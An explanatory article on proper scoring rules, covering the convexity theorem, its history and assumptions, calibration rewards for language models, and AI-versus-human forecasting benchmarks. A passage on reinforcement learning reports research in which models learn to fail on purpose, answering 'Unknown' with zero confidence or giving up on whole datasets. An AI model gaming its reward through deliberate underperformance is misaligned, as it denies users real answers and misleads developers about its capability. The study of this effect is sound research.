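# Proper scoring rules: the characterization theorem and the honest elicitation of forecasts

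## What a proper scoring rule is, and why each one comes from a convex function

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the outcome that followed and returns a number, used to grade the forecast or to pay the forecaster. The rule is proper if no forecaster can raise her expected score by stating a probability other than the one she believes. The subject began in weather forecasting, where the statistician G. W. Brier proposed the first such rule in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how economists have since used these rules to elicit beliefs, organisers of forecasting tournaments to grade contestants, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers to fit models to data.

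Many formulas that look reasonable are not proper. Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, and every convex function yields a proper scoring rule. A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. John McCarthy stated this theorem about scoring rules in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971.

### Paying for a forecast of rain

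Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7. She announces a probability p, and her employer (called the principal in this literature) pays her 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if it rains and 1 − p² dollars if it stays dry. Healy (2026) works through this rule in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics. If the forecaster announces 0.7, she gets 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she announces 0.9, she gets 0.99 or 0.19 and expects 0.75. Exaggerating gains her eight cents if it rains but loses her 32 cents if it doesn't, which is a bad trade when the probability of rain is only 0.7.

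The same result holds for any belief, not just 0.7. If q is her belief and p is her report, her expected payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Her report affects only the last term, a penalty that is zero when p = q.

A simpler contract, the linear score, pays p dollars if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. It is improper, even though it also pays more for a higher probability on what happened. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars from announcing 0.7, but 0.70 dollars from announcing 1. With belief q, her expected payment is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), a straight line in p with slope 2q − 1. She should therefore announce 1 if q is above one half and 0 if it is below, so the employer learns only which side of one half her belief is on.

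### Definitions

Let there be m possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A forecast is a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₘ) that sum to one. A scoring rule is a function S(p, i), the score of forecast p when outcome i occurs, and higher is better. (Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent writers, flip the sign and minimise a loss.) A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects

S(p, q) = q₁S(p, 1) + … + qₘS(p, m).

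The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. Strict propriety is usually the more useful property, because a rule that pays the same amount whatever happens is also proper, as Border's *Convexity and incentive design* points out. Multiplying a rule by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change how reports compare, so it preserves propriety.

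The expected score function, G(q) = S(q, q), gives the score that an honest forecaster with belief q expects. For the rain contract, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.75 at q = 0.5 and rises to 1 at q = 0 and q = 1.

Propriety concerns whether a forecaster reports what she believes. Under a proper rule, a forecaster with poor beliefs still expects her best score from reporting them honestly, although she scores badly. Calibration is part of the separate question of whether her beliefs match the world. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30 percent of the events to which she gives 30 percent happen, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful, since someone who announces the historical frequency of rain every morning is calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring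 Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore treat calibration as a constraint and ask for forecasts as sharp (as concentrated on few outcomes) as that constraint permits.

### A menu of bets

Savage understood the theorem by treating a scoring rule as a menu of bets, which Healy draws line by line. If we plot a bet's expected payment against the forecaster's belief in rain, from 0 to 1, we get a straight line. Its height at the left edge is the payment if it stays dry, and its height at the right edge is the payment if it rains. A $100 bet on rain rises from $0 to $100, a $100 bet against rain falls from $100 to $0, and a sure $75 is flat. A forecaster choosing among these three takes the one whose line is highest at her belief. She bets against rain if her belief is below 0.25, takes the sure $75 if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and bets on rain if it is above 0.75, so her choice reveals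 which interval her belief is in.

Adding more bets, each the best choice over some range of beliefs, makes the intervals narrower. In the limit there is one line for every belief, so the choice reveals the belief exactly. The upper edge of all the lines is then a smooth convex curve, and each line is tangent to it. Reporting p means picking the line that touches the curve at p.

### The theorem

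A subgradient extends the idea of a tangent to functions of several variables and to curves with corners. The vector G′(p) is a subgradient of G at p if

G(q) ≥ G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p) for every q,

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up. The right-hand side is a line, or with more outcomes a plane, that touches G at p and lies nowhere above it.

In Gneiting and Raftery's form for finitely many outcomes, a regular scoring rule is proper if and only if

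S(p, i) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′ᵢ(p) for each outcome i,

where G is a convex function on the set of forecasts, G′(p) is a subgradient of G at p, and G′ᵢ(p) is its i-th entry. The rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, so that no stretch of its graph is straight. "Regular" means that all scores are finite, except that S(p, i) may be minus infinity when pᵢ = 0. A forecaster can thus incur an unlimited penalty only for an outcome she had called impossible. The entries of the subgradient have the same latitude, and zero times minus infinity counts as zero.

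When there are two outcomes and p now stands for the probability of rain, the formula reduces to S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p). In Healy's picture, the tangent at p meets the right edge at height S(p, 1) and the left edge at height S(p, 0).

To prove that a convex function gives a proper rule, start with G and define S by the formula. A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects the average of S(p, i) with weights qᵢ. The first two terms of the formula don't involve i, so averaging leaves them alone, and the last term averages to G′(p)·q. Hence

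S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p).

So the expected score S(p, q) is the tangent to G at the report p, evaluated at the belief q. Because G is convex, the tangent never lies above it, so S(p, q) ≤ G(q). Setting p = q gives S(q, q) = G(q), so reporting the true belief gives an expected score of G(q), and no other report gives a higher one.

Now suppose that G is strictly convex and that some report p ≠ q did as well as q. The tangent at p would meet G at both p and q, so it would be the line joining those two points. Because G is strictly convex, it lies below that line halfway between p and q. But the tangent can't be above G anywhere, so no such p exists.

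For the converse, start with a regular proper rule and define G(q) = S(q, q). Regularity makes this finite, since any infinite penalty has weight zero in an honest forecaster's expectation. Hold a report p fixed and S(p, q) is linear in the belief q, because it is just a weighted sum with weights qᵢ. Propriety means that G(q) is the largest of these values over all reports p. So G is a maximum of linear functions, and any such maximum is convex. To see it directly, let r be a mixture of two beliefs, r = λa + (1 − λ)b. Then

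G(r) = λS(r, a) + (1 − λ)S(r, b) ≤ λG(a) + (1 − λ)G(b),

where the equality is linearity and the inequality is propriety applied at a and at b. If the rule is strictly proper and a ≠ b, the inequality is strict for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

The list of scores S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) serves as the subgradient G′(p). With this choice, G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p) = S(p, p) + S(p, q) − S(p, p) = S(p, q) ≤ G(q), which is the subgradient inequality. The first two terms in the formula then cancel, leaving S(p, i).

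The entries of q − p sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of a subgradient gives another subgradient. If the principal paid out the entries of any subgradient, that number could vary with the report, and the forecaster would favor reports where it was largest. Subtracting G′(p)·p cancels the added number. Border instead eliminates the extra subgradients by extending G from probabilities to all lists of nonnegative numbers, so that doubling a list doubles the value of G.

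### The price of a misreport

The rain contract comes from G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1. At a report of 0.9, the curve has height 0.91 and slope 0.8. At the belief of 0.7, the tangent is 0.16 lower, at 0.75, which is the expectation found earlier. The curve's height there is 0.79, the expectation from an honest report, so exaggerating lowers the expectation by 0.04.

For a smooth, strictly convex G this gap is the Bregman divergence,

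d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)·(q − p) = S(q, q) − S(p, q).

Here it equals (p − q)², the penalty term in the rain contract.

The same picture shows why the linear score fails. The expected score for an honest report is p² + (1 − p)², which is convex, so checking only for convexity would not rule it out. But the line for a report of p has slope 2p − 1, while the curve has slope 4p − 2 there, so the line cuts through the curve except when p is one half. Replacing these lines with tangents gives scores of 2p − p² − (1 − p)² for rain and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² for dry weather. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, the expected score for an honest report is still 0.58, and the expected score for reporting certain rain is now 0.40.

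Three strictly proper rules appear often in the literature. In the table, Σ is the sum over all outcomes j, and ‖p‖ is the length of the forecast vector, the square root of Σ pⱼ².

| Rule | Score S(p, i) | Expected score function G(p) | Expected loss from reporting p while believing q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² − 1 | Σ pⱼ² − 1 | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² |
| Log | log pᵢ | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) |
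| Spherical | pᵢ/‖p‖ | ‖p‖ | ‖q‖ − (p·q)/‖p‖ |

The Brier score is minus the squared error, summed over outcomes, between the forecast and a list with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. With two outcomes the sum counts the same error twice, so the rain contract is one plus half the Brier score. The log score uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Its G is negative Shannon entropy, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the spherical score, a forecaster with belief q expects a score of ‖q‖ times the cosine of the angle between report and belief, so the expected loss from misreporting depends on that angle.

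### Corners and vertical tangents

The proof doesn't require G to be smooth. The zero-one score is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs and 0 otherwise, with the reward split if there are ties. An honest forecaster's expected score is G(q) = max qⱼ. For a rain forecast, the graph of G is a V with its corner at one half. The rule is proper because the tangent to each arm of the V is the line through that arm, and neither line lies above the other arm. It isn't strictly proper because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 has the same expected score, 0.7, for every report above one half.

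At the corner, many lines touch the V without rising above it, and the theorem lets the principal choose any of them. Splitting the reward in a tie corresponds to choosing the flat line. Awarding every tie to rain corresponds to choosing another line and would be just as proper. A Bregman divergence, however, measures the gap to the tangent, and the V has no unique tangent at the corner. The straight arms are a second obstacle, since the gap is zero between different probabilities on the same arm. The loss S(q, q) − S(p, q) still exists and is never negative, but as Gneiting and Raftery note, it isn't a Bregman divergence.

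At the edge of the set of forecasts, the slope of the convex function behind the log score becomes infinite. No finite subgradient exists there, so it is no longer obvious that every convex function yields a rule. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, settled this for finitely many outcomes with a theory of subgradients that can take infinite values. On the full set of forecasts, any convex G gives a proper rule for any choice of these extended subgradients, and if G is strictly convex, the rule is always strictly proper.

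### Who established what

McCarthy's 1956 note, "Measures of the value of information", addressed a practical problem that McCarthy (1981) later described in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client who pays a weatherman for advice must motivate him to reveal his actual subjective probabilities, and to make the same observations the client would make if the client were bearing the costs. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

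Convexity also matters for this second problem. In the rain contract, a forecaster who gives rain a 0.5 chance expects 0.75. If an observation would move her probability to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chances, she expects 0.79 after making it, so the observation is worth up to 0.04 to her. Because G is convex, information never has negative value under a proper rule, and the curvature of G determines how much it is worth. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) build on this in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, where a principal who can choose G can arrange for experts to do the work only when their report is worth more than it costs them.

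Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety. He stated the theorem without proof. By McCarthy's own account, he had already lost interest when the mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error affecting the case of only two possible weather outcomes. A. D. Hendrickson and R. J. Buehler published a full proof in 1971.

Savage's paper of the same year made the representation by tangents central to a theory of eliciting personal probabilities, though he called his version of the formula "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery made the representation rigorous by adding the regularity condition, and extended it from finite lists of outcomes to general spaces, including forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. Their report became a journal article in 2007 and is now the standard reference. For yes-or-no events, Mark Schervish gave another representation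 in 1989 that builds proper scores from simple decision problems.

### What the theorem assumes

In the proof, we compare S(p, q) with S(q, q) and conclude that the forecaster will report q. This conclusion depends on three assumptions about the forecaster and the world.

1. The forecaster maximises the expected score and nothing else. If the score is money, she must value each dollar equally, as a risk-averse person does not, and she must have no stake in what the principal does with her answer. Fang and colleagues make the assumption of risk neutrality explicit.

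2. The principal observes the outcome. Savage saw the trouble here. In a passage that Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reprints, he considers a geologist whose opinion helps to decide whether a company drills an oil well. Some of the events in question "may never be tested precisely because of his advice", and then there is nothing to score. Savage gives the same warning about surgery that no one ventures and students whom a college turns away.

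3. The report does not affect the outcome. Throughout the proof the belief q stays put while the report p varies. McCarthy listed this among his assumptions in 1956: neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, who quote him, observe that most work on scoring rules has assumed the same. If the forecast is a performative prediction, one that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts, the forecaster chooses the tangent and also the point at which to read it, and the inequality no longer tells her to be honest.

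## How proper scores differ, and which ones train and grade AI systems

When those three assumptions hold, every strictly proper score rewards honesty, but the scores penalize errors differently. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal when choosing between two imperfect forecasters or training a model that will always be somewhat wrong, though it hardly matters to a forecaster who can state her belief exactly.

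### Errors and the decisions they spoil

Suppose a town must decide whether to salt its roads tonight, with costs scaled so that it loses q if it salts and no ice forms, and 1 − q if it doesn't salt and ice forms. If ice has probability b, the expected loss is (1 − b)q from salting and b(1 − q) from not salting, so salting is better exactly when b is above q. A town with cheaper salt has a lower threshold q.

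Schervish proved in 1989 that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of such losses. If there is one decision maker for every threshold between 0 and 1, and all of them act on the same forecast, the forecaster's score falls short of the best possible score by the sum of their losses, each weighted according to its threshold. If the expected score function G is smooth, the weight at threshold q is G″(q), the curvature of G at that point. Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report puts a minus sign in front of G″(q), but this is a mistake, because it would make the weights negative for a convex G.

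A forecaster who believes b and reports p misleads only the decision makers whose thresholds lie between the two. Each of them expects to lose |b − q| by acting wrongly, so the misreport costs

∫ |b − q| G″(q) dq, taken between p and b.

For the rain contract, G″ is 2 everywhere, and the integral is (p − b)². The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally. For the log score, the weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 200 at 0.005, and grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1.

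If one forecaster reports 0.01 when the true probability is 0.001, and another reports 0.509 when it is 0.5, both are off by 0.009. Under the Brier score (counting the error once, as in the rain contract), each loses 0.000081 more on average than by reporting the true probability. Under the log score, the first loses about 0.0067 more and the second about 0.00016, a roughly fortyfold difference. Someone who insures against rare disasters would prefer the log score, because a tenfold error in a small probability would make her prices badly wrong. But under the log score, a single event can outweigh a long record. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.001 to something that then happens loses 6.9, compared with just under 1 under the Brier score.

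Schervish's formula in its basic form requires scores without certain kinds of jumps. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, found one that needs neither continuity nor derivatives. Choose any payment T(p) for rain that never falls as p rises. The payment for dry weather is then

F(p) = C − pT(p)/(1 − p) + ∫ T(u)/(1 − u)² du, taken from ½ to p,

where only the constant C, and to some extent the value at p = 1, remain free. This allows a repair of the improper linear contract from the previous section. Keep the payment of p dollars for rain, replace the 1 − p for dry weather with p + log(1 − p), and the contract is strictly proper. The same odd-looking pair turns up below as a reward for language models.

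### Why the log score is the only local one

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. With two outcomes, every score is local because one probability fixes the other. With three or more, the log score is the only proper local score, up to a positive multiple and an added amount that depends only on the outcome.

To see why, let fᵢ(pᵢ) be the score when outcome i occurs, and assume these functions are smooth. A forecaster with belief q maximises her expected score, Σ qᵢfᵢ(pᵢ). At her best report, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so qᵢfᵢ′(pᵢ) is the same for all i. Because the score is proper, her best report is p = q, so qᵢfᵢ′(qᵢ) is the same for all i, whatever q is. If q₁ stays fixed while probability shifts between outcomes 2 and 3, the quantity for outcome 1 doesn't change, so the quantities for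 the other two don't change either, even though q₂ and q₃ do. Hence x fᵢ′(x) is a constant, and fᵢ(x) is that constant times log x, plus a second constant.

José Bernardo proved the corresponding result for continuous quantities in 1979. He favoured locality because he thought a scientist should be judged only on the probability she gave to the neighbourhood of the truth. Weather forecasters have disagreed. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecaster who was sure of 20 did better than one who was sure of 35, but the log score gives both an infinite penalty. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score for such cases. It is the integral, over all temperatures y, of the Brier score for the forecast that the temperature will be at or below y. The forecaster who was sure of 20 then loses 1, and the one who was sure of 35 loses 14.

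### Which summaries a score can elicit

A principal often wants a single number, such as expected sales, rather than a whole distribution. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), Gneiting calls a summary elicitable if some score makes its true value the forecaster's only best answer. The term builds on work by Kent Osband and by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham. The mean is elicitable, through squared error or any other Bregman divergence, and so are the median and other quantiles.

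The variance isn't elicitable on its own. Suppose some score did elicit it. A forecaster who is certain the quantity is 0 and another who is certain it is 1 both have variance 0, so "0" is the best answer for each. A third forecaster gives the two values equal chances. Her expected score for any answer is the average of the first two forecasters' expected scores, so "0" is the best answer for her as well, even though her variance is 1/4. The principal can still obtain the variance by asking for the mean of the quantity and the mean of its square, and calculating it from them. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, is popular in finance and isn't elicitable on its own either.

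A grader has to tell forecasters beforehand either the score or the summary she wants, as a simulation by Gneiting shows. A statistician who knows how a volatile asset price is generated forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05 and an optimist always forecasts 5. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and the optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast. The statistician loses on those two measures because they reward summaries other than the mean.

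### Log scoring on text

Language models are first trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so training applies the log score to each token. Adding the log scores of successive tokens gives the log score of the whole passage.

Because the loss is strictly proper, its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow each context in the text. Gneiting and Raftery treat this as one case of a general estimation method, in which maximising the average of any strictly proper score over a sample gives an estimate that approaches the true parameter as the sample grows. If the model can't fit exactly, the choice of score affects the result, because each score weights errors differently.

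The optimal prediction gives the probability of the next word in the text, not the probability that the resulting statement is true. If 90 percent of the documents that contain "lightning never strikes the same place" continue with "twice", then the right probability for "twice" is 0.9, even though lightning can strike the same place twice. A developer who wants a model to state how likely its own answer is to be true needs to score those stated probabilities as well.

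### Rewarding stated confidence

The models that reason at length before answering get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. A wild guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance, and training tends to make models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c along with its answer, and use the reward

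1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong.

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a model one point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. A model gains no advantage by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, because it avoids the penalty but its total reward is zero. A model that honestly states its probability p of being right expects p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below zero. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely.

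The log score fails this test. An answer with probability p = 0.2 of being correct, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8, or about −0.30. An answer certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, does better because it earns 0. In general, if correctness earns λ points, the expected reward under honest reporting is λp + G(p). Because G is convex, the slope λ + G′(p) is smallest at p = 0, so the most likely answer is always best if λ + G′(0) is at least zero. For the Brier score, G′(0) is −1, so one point for correctness is just enough. For the log score, G′(0) is minus infinity, the vertical tangent described earlier, so no number of points is enough.

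Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1 percent and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after RLCR.

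*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports larger losses in accuracy. RLCR lowered a similar model's accuracy on mathematics problems by about 2 points, and that of a Llama-based model by more than 7 points (52.1 percent against 59.5). Calibration improved in both cases. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and a limited training run can end with a much worse one.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to fail on purpose when the reward favours it, which they call confidence reward hacking. They used three small open models and four datasets, and varied only the reward. The table gives the percentage of right answers for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on easy, medium and hard questions. "Hybrid" is the repaired linear contract, which gives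 a reward of c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays if p is below | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63 / 43 / 21 | 53 / 39 / 42 |
| Correctness + log | 0.65 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 0.50 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | never | 63 / 42 / 20 | 51 / 38 / 40 |
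| Hybrid | never | 61 / 40 / 19 | 33 / 23 / 29 |

On the altered HotpotQA, the relative losses are largest on the hard questions, as expected from a model that stops attempting questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0, and on DeepMath it stopped attempting any questions.

The incentive to fail on purpose doesn't by itself determine whether accuracy falls, though. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier reward did almost no harm, and the log reward lowered accuracy on hard questions only from 32 to 27 percent. The hybrid never rewards failure, yet accuracy under it fell a long way on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues also cut the log score's weight to about 0.19. With that weight, failing on purpose raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3 percent, and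 accuracy held up.

A confidence in a single answer still gives much less information than a distribution over possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several answers, each with a confidence, and include a Brier term for each one in the reward. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, this model found more of them than a model trained to give a single answer, but its first answer was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model.

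### Grading forecasters

For grading, the Brier score has a convenient property: it splits into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973. Written as a loss,

Brier = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster announces a 0.7 chance of rain on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. She announces 0.1 on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Her calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability she announced and how often it rained. She was off by 0.1 on the first group and exact on the second, so the error is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency of rain (0.6 and 0.1) and the overall frequency of 0.3, which is 0.06. Base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus base uncertainty, or 0.004 − 0.06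 + 0.21 = 0.154. Announcing 0.3 every day, which is calibrated but has no resolution, would score 0.21.

Base uncertainty is a property of the questions, and the forecaster can't change it. In a desert where it rains on 5 days in 100, announcing 0.05 every day takes no skill and scores 0.0475, far better than our forecaster. So scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, and a raw score means little without a baseline. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only modestly better than the 0.216 earned by announcing the base rate every time. The smallest model scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. These models are now some generations old.

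Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with a skill score, the share of a reference forecast's loss that the forecaster removes. Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast gives a 0.3 chance of rain on a single day and the forecaster agrees. If she reports 0.3, her skill is zero. If she reports 0.07, her expected skill is about 0.43, because the reference loses only 0.09 on a dry day but 0.49 on a wet one, and dividing by the smaller loss inflates her gain on a dry day. Murphy showed that the benefit of such hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is safer to compare forecasters by the difference in their scores on the same questions.

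### AI systems against people and markets

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters led clearly, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.122 or more for the best models. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for current information. A test of whether its accuracy equals the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

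The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a practice Good Judgment criticizes in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. In the spring of 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still put the superforecasters well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, with a score of roughly 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI.

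Another problem with those market questions is that forecasters receive the market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with that price in August. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median, so parity on these questions may mostly mean that both stayed near the price.

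Live contests avoid comparing bots with an outdated human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that bases its points on the log score, pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, posted on December 1, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a margin indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup in August. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, though he counts conditional questions ("if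 this happens, how likely is that?") among those still open. Rough parity fits all of this evidence, unlike a clear lead for either side.

Results against prediction markets are similar. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight recent models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, with access only to information public by that date. They report 100 × (1 − √Brier), which gives 50 points for always forecasting 0.5 and 100 for perfect forecasts. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, without search, every model scored below the market. With search, six of the eight came within 3 points of the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. Over all the questions, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58 points, so its squared error was about 69 percent of that from always forecasting 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored within a point of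 GPT-6 Astra but had nearly twice the calibration error (0.110 against 0.058).

There is little evidence on questions about AI itself, and the closest breakdowns are for technology in general. Wang and colleagues' technology questions include whether GPT-6 would be out by the end of September. Technology was one of three fields in which live web search helped much more than a news archive, probably because companies announce releases on their own pages. The four Claude models in Li and colleagues' study, which had no access to search, scored between 0.159 and 0.190 on 95 science and technology questions, about as well as they did on other subjects.

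A principal also can't tell from a ranking whose forecast to use. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four language models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. After recalibration, the best model's Brier loss was still 25 percent higher than the existing forecast's. But mixing the models' forecasts into the existing one, with weights learned from earlier questions, lowered its loss by 3.35 percent. Let d be the gap between a model's forecast and the existing one, and e the existing forecast's error. The best mixture of the two lowers the expected loss by (E[de])²/E[d²], so even a model with a poor score helps whenever its disagreements with the existing forecast line up with that forecast's errors. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first, the gain from mixing fell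 by about half.

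## When the forecaster wants something other than a high expected score

When we compare people, models and markets by their scores, we assume that each forecast is what the forecaster believes. That is safe only if she cares about nothing but her expected score and if the outcome is eventually observed. Each way these conditions can fail distorts reports differently, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

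### Risk aversion

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who asks an analyst to report the probability r that a project will succeed. She pays him 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the analyst believes the probability is 0.75. If he reports that, he gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. If he reports 0.5, he gets 75 either way. An analyst who is risk-averse enough will prefer the certain 75.

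Milder risk aversion leads to a report somewhere in between. If the analyst's utility is the square root of his pay, his best report is about 0.69. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that for the usual scores with two outcomes, a risk-averse forecaster shades her report towards one half, and shades it more the more risk-averse she is. Her report for outcome i is

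pᵢu′(sᵢ) / Σ pⱼu′(sⱼ),

where p is her belief, sᵢ is what her report pays if i occurs, and u′ is her marginal utility, the value to her of one more dollar. An extra dollar matters more when she has less, so she reports as if the badly paid outcomes were likelier than she thinks.

The log score has an exact solution. Suppose the principal pays a fixed amount plus b times the log score, and the forecaster's utility from m dollars is −exp(−αm), where α measures her risk aversion. The odds she reports are then her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). With αb = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) reports 3 to 1, or 0.75. Lowering b brings her report closer to her true belief, but scaling the payments doesn't change the report of a forecaster whose risk aversion is constant relative to the size of her pay.

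A principal who knows the utility function can correct for it by paying u⁻¹(S) instead of the proper score S, as Fang and colleagues observed. The analyst with square-root utility should get the square of the quadratic score, 100[1 − (r − x)²]². An honest report of 0.75 then pays 87.9 if the event happens and 19.1 if it doesn't. His utility is ten times the original score, so honesty is optimal again. Liu and Saona extend the characterization theorem to exponential utility with risk aversion θ, showing that a rule is proper exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) are the tangents of a positive concave function.

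If the principal doesn't know the analyst's utility function, she can pay him in lottery tickets. The score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes his chance of winning a fixed prize. He then wins with probability 0.8125 if he is honest and 0.75 if he reports 0.5, and anyone who wants the prize prefers the higher chance. The log score can't be scaled this way because it has no lower bound. People also don't always respond to lotteries as the theory predicts. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) cites an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which lottery tickets did even worse than money at producing risk-neutral behaviour.

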